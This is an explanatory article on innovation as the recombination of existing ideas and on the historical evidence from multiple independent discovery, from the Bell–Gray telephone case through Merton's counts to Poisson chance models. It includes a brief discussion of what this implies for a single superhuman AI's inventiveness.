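# Innovation as recombination in social networks, and the evidence from multiple independent discovery

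## The question and the terms it needs

Innovation as recombination is the view that most inventions and discoveries come from combining ideas that already circulate in a connected population, and that exceptional individuals contribute much less than they are given credit for in popular history. Sociologists, economists, anthropologists and legal scholars have each developed versions of it. They rely heavily on multiple independent discovery, in which two or more people arrive at the same idea without copying one another. The view bears on how historians assign credit, what patents are for, and whether a single artificial intelligence far above human level could out-invent a whole civilization.

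### Bell, Gray and 14 February 1876

The telephone is a standard example of multiple independent discovery. On 14 February 1876 the United States Patent Office received a patent application from Alexander Graham Bell, a teacher of the deaf. A few hours later it received a caveat from Elisha Gray, a professional inventor from Chicago. A caveat was a formal notice that an inventor had a design and wanted time to finish it. For a year it entitled the inventor to a warning if anyone else applied for a conflicting patent. Both men described sending speech down a wire by making the electrical resistance of a circuit rise and fall with the voice.

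The patent examiner found that the two filings conflicted on three points: a receiver driven by undulating currents, the method of making those undulations by varying the resistance, and their use to carry vocal sounds. The list appears in the record of the *Telephone Cases*, the later Supreme Court litigation, which Justia reproduces. On 19 February the patent office notified Gray that he had three months to file a full application. Six days later it withdrew the notice, and on 7 March it issued Bell's patent.

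*Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1981) traces how Bell and Gray each arrived at the invention. Neither set out to build a telephone. In 1872 Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company, had adopted a system that sent two messages along one wire at once, and anyone who could send many more stood to become rich. Bell and Gray both had the idea of giving each message its own musical tone. Gray got the idea in 1874 from his nephew, who was playing in the bathroom with a battery, a vibrating reed and an induction coil. When the nephew rubbed the zinc tub, his hand hummed at the pitch of the reed. Bell was studying speech, and a phonetician had pointed him to the work of the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz, who drove tuning forks with electric current.

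By the summer of 1875 each had concluded that a wire could carry a voice. That October Gray saw two boys playing with two cans joined by a taut string, and realised that a wire moving in a poorly conducting liquid could do electrically what the string did mechanically. He already knew about using liquid this way from his old firm, which had sold rheostats that changed a circuit's resistance according to how deep a metal rod stood in a liquid.

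The case may seem to show that Bell was dispensable, because without him the Patent Office would still have received a description of the telephone on the same day. On this reading, Bell was wrong when he wrote to his father two weeks after filing, "The whole thing is mine".

That answer is less secure because Bell and Gray knew of each other's work. Bell learned of Gray's experiments in the spring of 1874 and immediately sped up his own. By 1875, according to Hounshell, each suspected the other of spying. Arne Kaijser, in Ericsson's *Bell, Gray and the invention of the telephone*, says Gray hurried to file his caveat because he had heard of Bell's application. Even if that is right, it explains why they filed on the same day but not why they had the same idea, since Gray already had his design the previous autumn. Some also suspected that Bell's side had seen the caveat and then altered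 the application, but the Supreme Court rejected that charge in 1888.

A second difficulty is that Gray did not want to pursue the telephone. He told his attorney in October 1875 that it had "no commercial value at present", and his opinion had barely improved after he watched Bell demonstrate one in June 1876. He could still have forced a contest by filing a full application the day after the office ruled against him, but his attorney advised against it, his financial backer wanted him to work on the telegraph, and he did not file. Without Bell, the idea would have reached the Patent Office at the same time, but it might not have been developed. Or perhaps Gray would have taken it up once he had no competitor. We cannot test what would have happened without Bell, and much of the research on this subject is an attempt to get around that problem.

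### Two pictures of invention

In the older view, inventions come from rare minds. *Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) illustrates this view with a quotation from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says a complex new idea arises when "some person knuckles down, racks his brain, musters his ingenuity" and makes something. Schoolbooks teach the same view when they credit each machine to one inventor. American patent law also relies on it. An invention can't be patented if it would be obvious to ordinary workers in its field, a rule which presupposes that the inventions worth rewarding are those ordinary workers would have missed.

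The rival view is that innovation comes from the population. People pick up ideas from one another, and previously separate ideas reach the same person, who combines them. Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that an innovation doesn't need a heroic genius, just as a thought doesn't need one particular neuron. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley (2011) writes that the story of the lone genius inventor "is largely a myth", and he uses Bell's telephone as an example. It had a transmitter, a fluctuating current and a receiver. The German schoolmaster Philipp Reis had built a transmitter around 1860, Helmholtz had made an apparatus that turned signals into sounds, and Thomas Edison was also experimenting with the strength of the current.

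That inventory is fair, but it can mislead, because the existence of earlier parts does not mean there was an earlier telephone. Reis's transmitter opened and closed the circuit, which conveys the pitch of a note but loses most of what makes speech intelligible. The Supreme Court held that the publications about his device did not describe what Bell had patented. Lemley himself credits Bell with deciding to vary the current.

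Hardly anyone defends either view in its pure form. The sociologist Robert Merton, who did more than anyone to make repeated discovery a subject of study, thought the two views conflicted only when their supporters took them to extremes. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he looked for a theory that accommodated both.

### The basic terms

*Recombination* means making something new by joining ideas, parts or methods that already exist. Gray's transmitter, for example, joined a toy to a rheostat. Every machine has parts and every theory uses older concepts, so if we define the word too loosely, all invention is recombination and the claim is empty. We can give the claim content by specifying where the parts were beforehand and who was in a position to join them. Muthukrishna and Henrich treat recombination as one source of novelty, alongside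 lucky accidents and step-by-step improvement.

A *multiple*, in Merton's terminology, is a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently. They may make it years apart, as long as the later ones don't know of the earlier result. The University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*, drawing on Merton's work, gives the example of Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century English natural philosopher. Many of his findings remained unknown after his death, and others made them again. Independence is a matter of degree. The telephone is a multiple, but its inventors were not fully independent because the rivals watched each other.

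A *singleton* is a discovery known to have been made only once. The word "known" matters because a researcher who is halfway to a result and sees it published will usually drop the project, and historians won't count the unfinished work. A singleton may therefore be a discovery that only one person could have made, or one that others would soon have made.

*Redundancy* is the probability that someone else would have made a discovery if its actual discoverer had not. It depends on how many people are trying. Suppose ten teams each have an independent one-in-ten chance of solving a problem within five years. Without the team that succeeded, there is still a 61 percent chance that at least one of the other nine would solve it. If there had been only two teams, the remaining one would have a 10 percent chance. Historians rarely know these numbers. As Merton pointed out, the record of a multiple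 discovery includes the people who succeeded but usually omits those who tried and failed, so claims of inevitability always depend on unstated conditions.

In ordinary speech, "redundant" also means useless, and Merton distinguished that sense from the statistical one. An additional discoverer raises the odds that someone makes the discovery. He also raises the odds that other people notice it, because scientists sometimes publish results that everyone ignores until someone finds them again.

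*Counterfactual delay* is how much later a discovery would have come without its actual discoverer. It differs from redundancy because a discovery that someone else would almost certainly have made could still have come fifty years later. For people waiting for a medicine, that delay is what matters. Without Bell, the written idea of the telephone would have come a few hours later, but it is unknown how much longer people would have waited for a telephone they could buy.

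The last term, *collective brain*, is Henrich and Muthukrishna's name for a population whose members learn from one another and so produce innovations none could produce alone. In their theory, the group is the inventor. The theory also makes predictions about group size and copying, which need separate treatment.

### Counting pairs

Connection should matter because the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of ideas. Among *n* ideas there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Ten ideas make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the number of ideas more than quadruples the number of pairs. The number of three-idea combinations grows even faster, from 120 to 1,140.

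But a pair of ideas can be tried only if one person knows both. Two isolated villages might each have ten ideas, with none in common. Each village can try only the 45 pairs among its own ideas. The other 100 of the 190 possible pairs combine an idea from each village, so nobody can try them. A traveller who learns all twenty ideas can try those 100 pairs, even if she has invented nothing and is no cleverer than the villagers. If she carries only one idea from one village to the other, people there can try ten new pairs.

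There is also a limit to how many ideas one person can master. Suppose it is five of the twenty. Each person can then try at most ten pairs, so covering all 190 takes at least nineteen people, even if no two of them try the same pair. They would also have to know different ideas, because nineteen people who had all learned the same five would cover only ten pairs in total.

The example leaves out that most pairs are worthless and that counting them doesn't show which are useful. Trying a pair also takes time and sometimes a laboratory. Different parts can lead to the same device, as when Bell reached the telephone through acoustics and Gray through a toy and a rheostat. So the number of pairs is an upper limit on what there is to try, but it doesn't predict how many inventions will follow.

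### Three claims that do not stand or fall together

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims: that discoveries are redundant, that discoveries are recombinations, and that individual ability matters little. The confusion is old. In 1961, Merton wrote a magazine article on genius whose subtitle, quoted in Garfield's *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton* (2004), sets out an argument he wanted to get beyond. The argument is that lesser scientists duplicate the work of great ones so often that the discoveries would have been made anyway, and thus "the individual of genius is superfluous".

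None of the three claims implies either of the others, and invented cases are enough to show it.

- Redundancy implies neither recombination nor the unimportance of ability: two astronomers may find the same comet without joining any ideas, and three of the five people alive who are able to prove a theorem may all prove it.
- Recombination implies neither redundancy nor the unimportance of ability: perhaps only one person ever held both parts, and perhaps it took a remarkable eye to pick that pair out of the 190.
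- If ability matters little, discoveries may still be neither redundant nor recombinations, since a lucky accident asks for no great talent, may never happen twice and need not join anything to anything.

Merton held both that almost everything is redundant and that ability matters a great deal. He accepted that others would eventually have found what the great scientists found, but he thought it would have taken many people, each rediscovering a part, so that one genius was the "functional equivalent" of many scientists of varying talent. Even a long and solid list of multiples supports only the claim about redundancy and leaves the claim about ability open.

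### The question about AI

How much one superhuman mind could add to civilization's inventiveness depends on where inventions come from. If they come from rare minds, a mind far more exceptional than any human's should invent far more than any human has. But if the population picture is largely right, and inventiveness depends more on a civilization's network than on its best brains, that mind looks like one new member of a very large group. Its contribution would then depend on what reaches it and how fast it can try things out. People have argued over this since at least 2008.

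A system trained on much of what people have written holds ideas that no human reader could bring together, so it may not need someone to carry ideas between separate groups. It would still lack whatever nobody wrote down, and the more ideas it holds, the more pairs it would have to search to find the ones that work.

People use the phrase "a single AI" for three different things. It can mean one running instance, which is a program working on one task with its own limited working memory. It can mean one model run as many copies, perhaps many thousands at once, which can share results but all start from the same training and may therefore try to combine the same pairs of ideas. Or it can mean one company's whole fleet, including several different models, their shared records and tools, and the staff who direct them. The choice of meaning can settle the answer before anyone considers the evidence.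 Someone who thinks inventions come from networks can doubt that one running instance would ever outdo humanity and still expect a fleet to do so, because a fleet is itself a network.

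## Counting simultaneous inventions, 1917 to 1963

Social scientists began collecting multiples during a dispute about heredity. In the 1910s the followers of Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, held that a civilization's achievements depend on the inborn quality of its people. In *The Superorganic*, the American anthropologist Alfred Kroeber (1917) agreed that people inherit mental ability but denied that heredity could explain the growth of civilization. He argued that any large enough group contains about the same proportion of gifted people. Athens had almost the same hereditary stock in 450 BC as in 550 BC, yet its achievements were very different, so he concluded that something other than heredity had caused the change.

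Kroeber took multiple independent discoveries as evidence that the source of invention lay in the surrounding culture. Charles Darwin had held the idea of natural selection for twenty years without publishing it when Alfred Russel Wallace reached it independently, which prompted Darwin to publish. Kroeber asked what would have happened if Wallace had died at sea and Darwin had then died of an illness before publishing. He couldn't believe that biology would have stood still, and he inferred that other naturalists were close behind. That is plausible, but the fact that two people reached an idea is weak evidence that a third was about to.

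His other main case was Gregor Mendel, whose laws of heredity attracted almost no notice when he published them in the 1860s. In 1900 three botanists rediscovered them within weeks of each other. Kroeber thought that without those three, six others would have done it within the year, and that Mendelian heredity was discovered in 1900 "because it could have been discovered only then". Mendel had discovered the laws 35 years earlier, but Kroeber counted a discovery only when other scientists were ready to use it, which makes his claim of inevitability nearly true by definition.

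Kroeber called Darwin a genius and said that all inventors were unusually able. But he thought that what they invented depended on what their civilization gave them to work with, and that a hundred Aristotles among cave dwellers would have done less for science than a dozen plodding researchers of the twentieth century. He also admitted that talent may be specialised, so that Beethoven, born in Newton's place, would probably not have worked out calculus. He considered this a side issue, but it matters for redundancy, because if talent is specialised, far fewer people can replace a missing discoverer than the number of gifted people suggests.

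### The list of 148 inventions

Kroeber gave about fifteen examples and said that such examples could fill a volume. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 multiples in their article "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922). Ogburn reprinted the list in a book the same year, where it has 148 numbered entries.

Thomas gathered the cases from histories of science and of mechanical invention, so nearly all date from the few centuries before 1922. She and Ogburn put question marks beside doubtful dates and names, and wrote "claimed by" where historians still disagreed, as with the telescope, which has nine claimants. They left out the circulation of the blood because they judged Andrea Cesalpino's contribution in 1571 too different from William Harvey's in 1616. They said their most serious difficulty was that one person's version was sometimes more complete than another's.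 For instance, they credited both Newton and Edmond Halley with the inverse-square law of gravitation, but conceded that Halley's part may have been smaller. Despite the article's title, most of the list is science. The mathematical group has 27 entries and the chemical group 21, against 13 for mechanical inventions such as the sewing machine and the steamboat.

Ogburn and Thomas attributed inventions to two causes: the supply of mental ability and the existing culture, meaning accumulated tools, techniques and knowledge. Ogburn wrote that inventors come from the upper end of the range of inborn ability, but that this range can stay the same over a long period. If ability holds steady while inventions become more frequent, the increase has to come from culture. Need alone is not enough to produce an invention. People had always wanted to keep their babies from dying, but for most of history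 they lacked the knowledge to do it. Ogburn concluded that invention depends more on the existing culture than on necessity.

In this account, culture mainly supplies the parts for new inventions. Ogburn thought it highly probable that once people had the boat and the steam engine, someone would combine them. The inventors of the telegraph already had electricity, coils, batteries and circuits. The sounder and the code were newer, but they had forerunners in the electric bell and the alphabet.

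The more elements people have to work with, therefore, the more they will invent, and Ogburn compared this process to compound interest. Suppose a stock of 1,000 elements yields ten inventions a year. At a constant rate of interest, a stock of 2,000 would yield twenty. The number of possible pairs would rise from about 500,000 to about 2 million, so even with this rapid growth, people would turn a shrinking share of them into inventions. Ogburn used compound interest only as a standard of comparison. He pointed out that people lose techniques, that the steam engine led to far more inventions than the turbine did, and that growth comes in jumps.

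A stable supply of ability can't explain why inventions became more frequent, but a larger supply might still lead to more of them. Ogburn accepted that a population with more inborn ability would invent more.

*Innovation Without the Word* (2013), a study of Ogburn, says he was as important to the sociology of technology as Joseph Schumpeter was to the economics of innovation. Schumpeter, an Austrian economist, had already in 1911 described economic development as the carrying out of new combinations of productive resources, which might result in a new product, a new market or a new way of organising an industry. He gave the leading role to entrepreneurs, who need not have invented anything. In 1935 the American sociologist S. C. Gilfillan applied the idea to machines, describing an invention as a new combination of earlier devices, built up through many small additions. He estimated that,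 on average, 176 years passed between the first thought of an invention and the first working machine or patent, and another 50 before the invention was in important use. In that time many people can have the same idea, and having it first may make little difference.

### Merton and the forestalled discovery

In 1963 Merton complained that the study of multiples had hardly advanced since Ogburn and Thomas. His own 1961 paper, "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery", had begun to advance it, drawing on 264 multiples that he and his colleague Elinor Barber had examined. Of these, 179 were doublets, with two independent discoverers, 51 were triplets, and 34 had four or more discoverers. Li, Lin and Wu reanalysed the collection in *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) and date its cases from 1600 to 1950, an average of fewer than one a year.

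That number was too small to show that multiples are the normal case, and Merton instead argued that singletons are the exceptions that need explaining. The University of Turku essay on him quotes his claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". In his view, a singleton is usually a discovery that others would also have made if they had not stopped when they saw the result in print. Ogburn had made nearly the same point in 1922, when he wrote that nobody has occasion to make an invention again once it is widely known.

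A forestalled multiple leaves no second discovery for a historian to find. Merton recognized this problem and called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", in a passage quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014).

He therefore looked for indirect evidence in the way scientists behave. Scientists keep early results secret and publish prematurely to secure a claim, which they would have no reason to do if they were sure that nobody else could make the same discovery. A sample of eminent American researchers named rivalry as their most frequent motive after curiosity. Merton and Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Sigmund Freud had shown an interest in questions of priority, although his biographer Ernest Jones wrote that they bored him. On one of these occasions, Freud persuaded his co-author Josef Breuer to publish early because the French psychologist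 Pierre Janet had anticipated some of Breuer's results.

The historian John Hedley Brooke, writing in the *London Review of Books*, counted this among Merton's more plausible arguments. It is good evidence that scientists expect to have rivals, but weaker evidence that a given discovery had any, because a scientist who has lost one race may hurry for the rest of his career. Fear among researchers in a crowded field is also weak evidence about discoveries in fields where hardly anyone works.

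Merton also noticed that the idea of multiples was itself a multiple. He named about twenty writers who had found it, among them Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels, Albert Einstein and the editorial writers of the London *Times*, and he traced its main ingredients to Francis Bacon, some 350 years earlier. He took this as confirmation of the theory, though not all of the writers were independent, since Ogburn had read Kroeber and quoted his examples at length. The case also suggests that repeated discovery does not ensure that an idea is developed, because for at least a century and a half one person after another found this one and did nothing more with it.

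Merton applied the idea of redundancy to research funding. Officials in both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to stop funding several teams to work on the same problem. Merton replied that this could make sense for routine problems but was dangerous for hard ones. If ten independent teams each have a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem, cutting nine of them as wasteful reduces the chance of a solution from 65 percent to 10 percent.

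### Kelvin and thirty other scientists

Merton used the nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin to show how a genius could be both redundant and important. Merton and Barber went through about 400 of Kelvin's 661 scientific papers and addresses and found at least 32 discoveries that, by Kelvin's own account, other people had also made independently. Thirty other scientists contributed to these discoveries. Some, such as Helmholtz, were also great scientists, and others had more ordinary talent.

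Other people also made each of these 32 discoveries by Kelvin, but it took thirty of them to make them all. This is what Merton meant when he called a genius the equivalent of many lesser scientists. The count also goes against a simple version of the heroic theory, in which the greatest scientists make the discoveries that nobody else can, because Kelvin made a great many discoveries that others could make too.

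The count is an incomplete measure of what the world would have lost without Kelvin. It covers only the discoveries that somebody duplicated and that Kelvin acknowledged, so it doesn't show how many of his others were beyond his contemporaries. It also leaves out delay, since thirty people scattered across countries and decades might produce the same 32 results but take much longer to see how they fit together than one man who knew them all.

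### When two discoveries are the same

The historian Thomas Kuhn raised the most damaging objection in 1959, before Merton's papers appeared, in a study of the conservation of energy. Historians treated the discovery of this principle, that energy changes form while the total stays the same, as a classic multiple. Kuhn identified twelve Europeans who had grasped some essential part of it within a short period, and found that they had not all said the same thing. Some had worked out how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces. Others believed that heat, light, electricity and magnetism were forms of one underlying force. Kuhn concluded, in a passage Whitty quotes, that the period saw "the rapid and often disorderly emergence of the experimental and conceptual elements" of the theory, which scientists put together soon afterwards.

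This makes any count of multiples uncertain. Ogburn and Thomas listed the conservation of energy as one multiple with five discoverers and the mechanical equivalent of heat as another with four. Julius Mayer and James Joule appear in both. Depending on how strict they are, historians might find no multiple here or a single one with twelve discoverers. Kuhn's history is a problem for the claim that discoveries are redundant, but it fits recombination fairly well, because the parts built up among many people before anyone joined them.

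The economist Jacob Schmookler made a similar objection about technology in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). He argued that the lists grouped inventors under the name of a general class of device when they had often made quite different things. The electric light is an extreme example. Ogburn and Thomas credited it to J. W. Starr and to the team of Jobard and de Changy, while Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* names Thomas Edison, Joseph Swan and Alexander Lodygin. Both lists present the incandescent light as a multiple, but they have no names in common.

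One reply is that multiples need only be functionally equivalent. Li and colleagues apply this standard to scientific papers, looking for independent ones that build on the same idea to address similar problems. This is reasonable for many purposes, since a household that wants light doesn't care who invented the filament in its lamp. But it is a more modest claim, that without the actual inventor people would have had something that did the same job, which may have been worse, more expensive, or a poorer starting point for the next invention.

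It is easier to tell whether two discoveries are the same in mathematics, because one can say exactly what each person stated or proved. Takakazu Seki and Jacob Bernoulli both discovered the same sequence, now called the Bernoulli numbers, which appears in formulas for sums of powers. Seki's work was published posthumously in Japan in 1712, and Bernoulli's, also posthumously, in Switzerland in 1713. Whitty reports that historians who looked for contact between the two cultures judged that the two men had made the discovery independently.

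The same precision also makes it possible to identify results that look hard to duplicate. In 1977 two sets of mathematicians independently made the same conjecture about colouring the edges of certain networks. Tom Fowler proved it in 1998, in a long doctoral thesis that relied on difficult methods used only by a small, closely coordinated group. Whitty thinks the chance of a second proof that year was very remote. As far as anyone knows, the proof was a singleton, even though the conjecture was a multiple.

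### Independence, near misses and the missing total

It is often as hard to tell whether discoveries were independent as whether they were the same. Galileo is one of the nine claimants to the telescope in the 1922 list, but he built his after hearing reports of the Dutch instrument. Whitty describes a theorem in algebra whose two discoverers, Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson, were at the same institution at the critical time. Shared reading and shared problems don't count against the theory, because it predicts that people who start from the same materials will reach the same results. A case is disqualified as a multiple only if one discoverer had learned the result, or a large part of it, from another.

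Ogburn and Thomas also put Mendel and the three botanists of 1900 in a single entry, although 35 years separate them. In a passage quoted in *Revolutions in Chemistry*, Merton defended such cases by arguing that discoveries far apart on the calendar may be nearly simultaneous in "social and cultural time". *What's in a name?*, a paper about a rediscovered idea in biochemistry, objects that the theory that discoveries come when enough knowledge has accumulated doesn't explain why one person should get there decades early. Merton's defence also makes the theory harder to test, since a historian can always decide afterwards that two periods were alike in the ways that mattered.

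Other entries include attempts that nearly succeeded. The 1922 list credits the flying machine to the Wright brothers, Samuel Langley "and others". Langley's unpiloted models flew in 1896, but his piloted machine fell into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights flew in December 1903. His attempt is a good reason to think that someone else would have flown before long, but counting a failed attempt as an independent invention makes success look easier to repeat than it was.

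Even a perfect list of multiples would not show how common they are, because nobody had counted the discoveries that only one person made. Ogburn granted that one could compile a striking list of those too, but thought it would prove little, since any of them might have happened twice. The historical record could overstate how common multiples are, because quarrels over priority leave letters and lawsuits that make them easy to find. It could also understate it, because mathematicians, according to Whitty, tend to overlook simultaneous discoveries out of tact. Sociologists began to estimate the rate in the 1970s by surveying scientists. A quicker method was to use the numbers of doublets and triplets to estimate how many singletons there would be if chance alone decided who discovered what.

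## Chance models of multiple discovery, 1963 to 1986

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price published a simple chance model of discovery in his book *Little Science, Big Science*. He imagined a thousand apples on a tree and a thousand blindfolded people, each of whom reaches up at random and takes hold of one apple. The people are scientists, and the apples are discoveries they are in a position to make.

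Each person has a 999 in 1,000 chance of missing a given apple. The chance that all thousand people miss it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.368, so about 368 apples stay untouched. Another 368 have exactly one hand on them, 184 have two, 61 have three, 15 have four and about 4 have five or more. About 264 apples therefore end up in more than one hand, even though everyone is equally gifted and every apple is equally easy to reach.

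By coincidence, Merton's collection also had 264 multiples, so its counts can be compared directly with Price's. Merton had 179 doublets and 51 triplets, where the apple tree gives 184 and 61. The close match was a problem for the view that a long list of multiples showed discoveries to be inevitable, because Price's tree also produces many multiples even though more than a third of its apples are never picked.

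### The Poisson distribution and Merton's counts

Price's numbers come from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when there are many independent opportunities for it and each has a small chance of success:

P(k) = e^(−m) m^k / k!

Here P(k) is the share of discoveries that exactly *k* people make independently, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*, so 3! is 6. The only unknown is *m*, the average number of discoverers per findable discovery, including discoveries that nobody makes.

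In the apple tree example, *m* is 1 because there are as many hands as apples. In general, *m* is the number of people trying multiplied by each person's chance of success. A hundred people with a one-in-100 chance produce nearly the same distribution as a thousand people with a one-in-1,000 chance, so *m* alone is not enough to work out how able the individual scientists are. This holds only when each person's chance is small. Two people with an even chance each also average one success between them, but they both miss the discovery only a quarter of the time, and they can never produce a triplet.

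Merton's counts of doublets and triplets are enough to estimate *m*, because P(3)/P(2) = *m*/3. His 51 triplets and 179 doublets give a ratio of 0.285, so *m* is about 0.85. With that value, scientists would miss 43 percent of findable discoveries during the period, make 36 percent once, and make 21 percent more than once. The table scales the fitted model to match Merton's number of doublets.

| Independent discoverers | Merton's collection | Price's apples (*m* = 1) | Fitted model (*m* = 0.85) |
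|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not observable | 368 | 490 |
| 1 | not counted | 368 | 419 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | 11 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 | 2 |

If the fitted model is right, 37 percent of the discoveries made by at least one person are multiples. The proportion of discoverers whose discovery is also made by someone else is higher, at 57 percent, because every multiple has at least two discoverers. There is also a 57 percent chance that a typical discoverer's work would have been done without them. The attempts are independent, so removing one person doesn't change anyone else's chances, and the probability that at least one other person succeeds is 1 − e^(−0.85).

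In the model, about a third of findable discoveries have a single discoverer by chance alone, so these singletons need no further explanation, though Merton had thought they did.

### Too many crowded discoveries

The fitted model predicts 11 quadruplets, and Merton had 17. That difference could be due to chance, but the gap is wider for discoveries with five or more discoverers, where the model predicts two and Merton had 17. Two of his cases had nine discoverers each. With *m* at 0.85, only about one collection in 3,000 should contain even one such case.

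The most likely reason is that *m* isn't the same for every discovery. Some problems are easy or fashionable and attract many capable people, while others interest hardly anyone. Repeating the calculation that gave 0.85 with quadruplets and triplets gives an *m* of 1.33, and repeating it with Merton's six quintuplets and his quadruplets gives 1.76. If *m* were the same for every discovery, these estimates would differ only by chance. They rise because discoveries with many discoverers tend to be the ones that many people had a good chance of making.

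Historians may have added to the surplus by counting partly different ideas as the same discovery. Kuhn's objection applies most to the largest multiples, since treating twelve such ideas as one discovery creates a twelvefold multiple.

The number of discoveries that scientists miss in the model depends heavily on how much *m* varies between problems. Suppose there are a thousand problems, and half have an *m* of 1.9 and half an *m* of 0.1. The average is 1, as on Price's tree, and the number of multiples is similar, at about 285. But scientists now miss 527 discoveries instead of 368. Redundancy is 85 percent for the popular problems and 10 percent for the neglected ones, so we can infer very little about any particular discovery from the average.

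Discoveries with one discoverer or none have a lower *m*, on average, than those with two or three, so an estimate of *m* based on doublets and triplets is too high for them. If Merton's counts of doublets and triplets are accurate, the fitted model's 419 singletons and 490 missed discoveries are therefore minimum figures.

### Simonton's case for chance

In 1978 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton took up Price's suggestion in a study he describes in *Abstracts 1-199*, an annotated list of his publications. He fitted the Poisson distribution to Merton's collection and to the Ogburn and Thomas list, and found that it predicted almost all of the variation in how many multiples had two discoverers, three, four and so on.

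He concluded that individual discoveries are not probable enough to be inevitable. Many attempts, each with a low chance of success, will produce plenty of multiples but also leave a large proportion of potential discoveries unmade. He could infer this from a list that contains only successes because the formula links the chance that someone makes a discovery to the ratio of doublets to triplets. For that chance to be 95 percent, *m* has to be about 3, and at that value triplets are as common as doublets. Merton's list has three and a half times as many doublets as triplets. If discoveries had been close to certain, the list should contain far more discoveries made by three or more people.

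Simonton also thought that historians had overlooked many multiples, especially those with few discoverers, which would strengthen his conclusion. If Merton had found only two thirds of the real doublets and all of the triplets, *m* would fall to 0.57 and the share of missed discoveries would rise from 43 to 57 percent.

He thought luck played such a large part that the theory of the great genius was no more tenable than social determinism. The Poisson fit is weaker evidence against the genius theory, because the model would work about as well with differences in ability as without them, provided that each person's chance of making any one discovery stayed small. Kelvin could have made far more attempts than his colleagues, or better ones, and the distribution of multiples would look much the same.

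In 1979 Simonton tested three explanations, chance, genius and the *zeitgeist* (the view that the surrounding culture makes a discovery ripe), on a larger sample of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Two of his four tests concerned the distribution of multiples, across all fields and within each discipline. The other two concerned whether famous scientists took part in more multiples and whether they tended to make the discovery first. Chance fit the results best, followed by the zeitgeist.

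The theories are less opposed than that ranking suggests, and Simonton combined features of all three into one account. Culture most likely makes discoveries possible and brings people to work on them, and chance then determines who makes which discovery. Kroeber and Ogburn could have accepted most of this, but not that so many possible discoveries go unmade.

### News that stops rivals

In Price's tree model, nobody knows what anyone else has found, so news of a discovery can't stop others from making it again. The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed a rival model that included this effect of news in two 1983 papers, one of which they called a test of the communication theory.

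Brannigan and Wanner used the contagious Poisson, a variant in which each discovery changes the chance of the next one. The contagion is positive if the first discovery makes a second more likely. It is negative if news of the first discourages rivals, which makes large multiples rarer than in the simple Poisson model. They argued that the negative version fitted the historical record better than the simple Poisson did. The zeitgeist theory remained tenable under their model because it allowed for Merton's forestalled multiples.

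Simonton replied in 1986 that the simple Poisson is the contagious Poisson with the contagion set to zero, and that the contagion in the data was so close to zero that the two models made virtually the same predictions. Both implied that singletons outnumber multiples, and that the chance of a findable discovery going unmade is over one third, which puts *m* below about 1.1. He then estimated the contagion in his own data, in Merton's and in the Ogburn and Thomas list. It was small and positive in all three, whereas the communication theory requires it to be negative.

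Merton's collection contains 34 discoveries made independently by four or more discoverers, whereas the fitted model predicts 13. Negative contagion would make such discoveries rarer than the model predicts, so the surplus is evidence against it.

News may have stopped some rivals even if the estimate is positive, because differences in *m* between problems also produce a surplus of large multiples, which could hide the effect of news. For one common pattern of differences, the resulting distribution is mathematically identical to that of positive contagion. Counting the discoverers in each multiple therefore can't separate the effect of news from the variation between problems. The dates of the discoveries, and how long news took to reach each person, would help.

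Some researchers have worked in nearly the isolation that the simple model assumes. *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), an essay that applies the Poisson model to mathematical theorems, cites pairs of mathematicians separated by language and culture, and the limited flow of information between East and West during the Cold War. Such isolation was much more common before email and reliable international telephone calls, so a model that fits the centuries Merton studied may fit later ones poorly.

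### The discoveries nobody made

These models also estimate the share of discoveries that nobody makes, which Simonton called *nulltons*. Historians have not counted nulltons, and the estimate comes entirely from extending a curve fitted to the multiples.

The meaning of an unmade discovery also depends on the length of the period. Each person in Price's model reaches only once, but scientists can return to a problem for decades. In the essay on theorems, proofs arrive at random moments from the time someone first thinks of the conjecture. If effort stays constant, *m* grows in proportion to the time elapsed, so a field that has missed 43 percent of its findable discoveries after one period will have missed 18 percent after two and 8 percent after three. Even with low chances, a discovery that is uncertain within one generation can be nearly certain within a few, so Simonton's failures may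 be better evidence of long counterfactual delays than of permanent losses.

A model in which no discovery is missed can also fit Merton's counts. Suppose every discovery is eventually made, and others can duplicate it only until they hear of it. If the number of duplicators follows a Poisson distribution, its mean is twice the ratio of triplets to doublets, or 0.57. This model predicts about 10 quadruplets, close to the 11 from the simple Poisson, and it fails on the largest multiples in the same way. Merton's list therefore gives almost no reason to prefer either model, even though the simple Poisson implies that 43 percent of discoveries are never made.

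Simonton met the same difficulty in 1986, when he ran six successive versions of a computer simulation of multiple discovery. He kept the same underlying chance process throughout and added complications, such as letting the supply of discoveries run out, letting scientists hear about one another's successes and failures, and varying the probability of success. The versions produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of nulltons. This undermines his earlier inference from the multiples to a large proportion of failures, but doesn't affect the more modest claim that multiples don't prove inevitability.

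He also used thought experiments to consider what happens when one discovery is causally linked to another. In Price's tree, picking one apple never causes another to grow, but a real discovery can depend on an earlier one, as the telegraph depended on the battery. The chance models take the supply of findable discoveries as given, so they can't show whether that supply comes from recombination.

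Choosing between the models requires a count of singletons. The simple Poisson model implies that 37 percent of discoveries made are multiples, and the version in which every discovery is certain to be made implies 43 percent. In structural biology, where a shared database records nearly every protein model, Clancy reports a measured multiple rate of 2.9 percent.

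## Population size and long-run technological growth, from 1990

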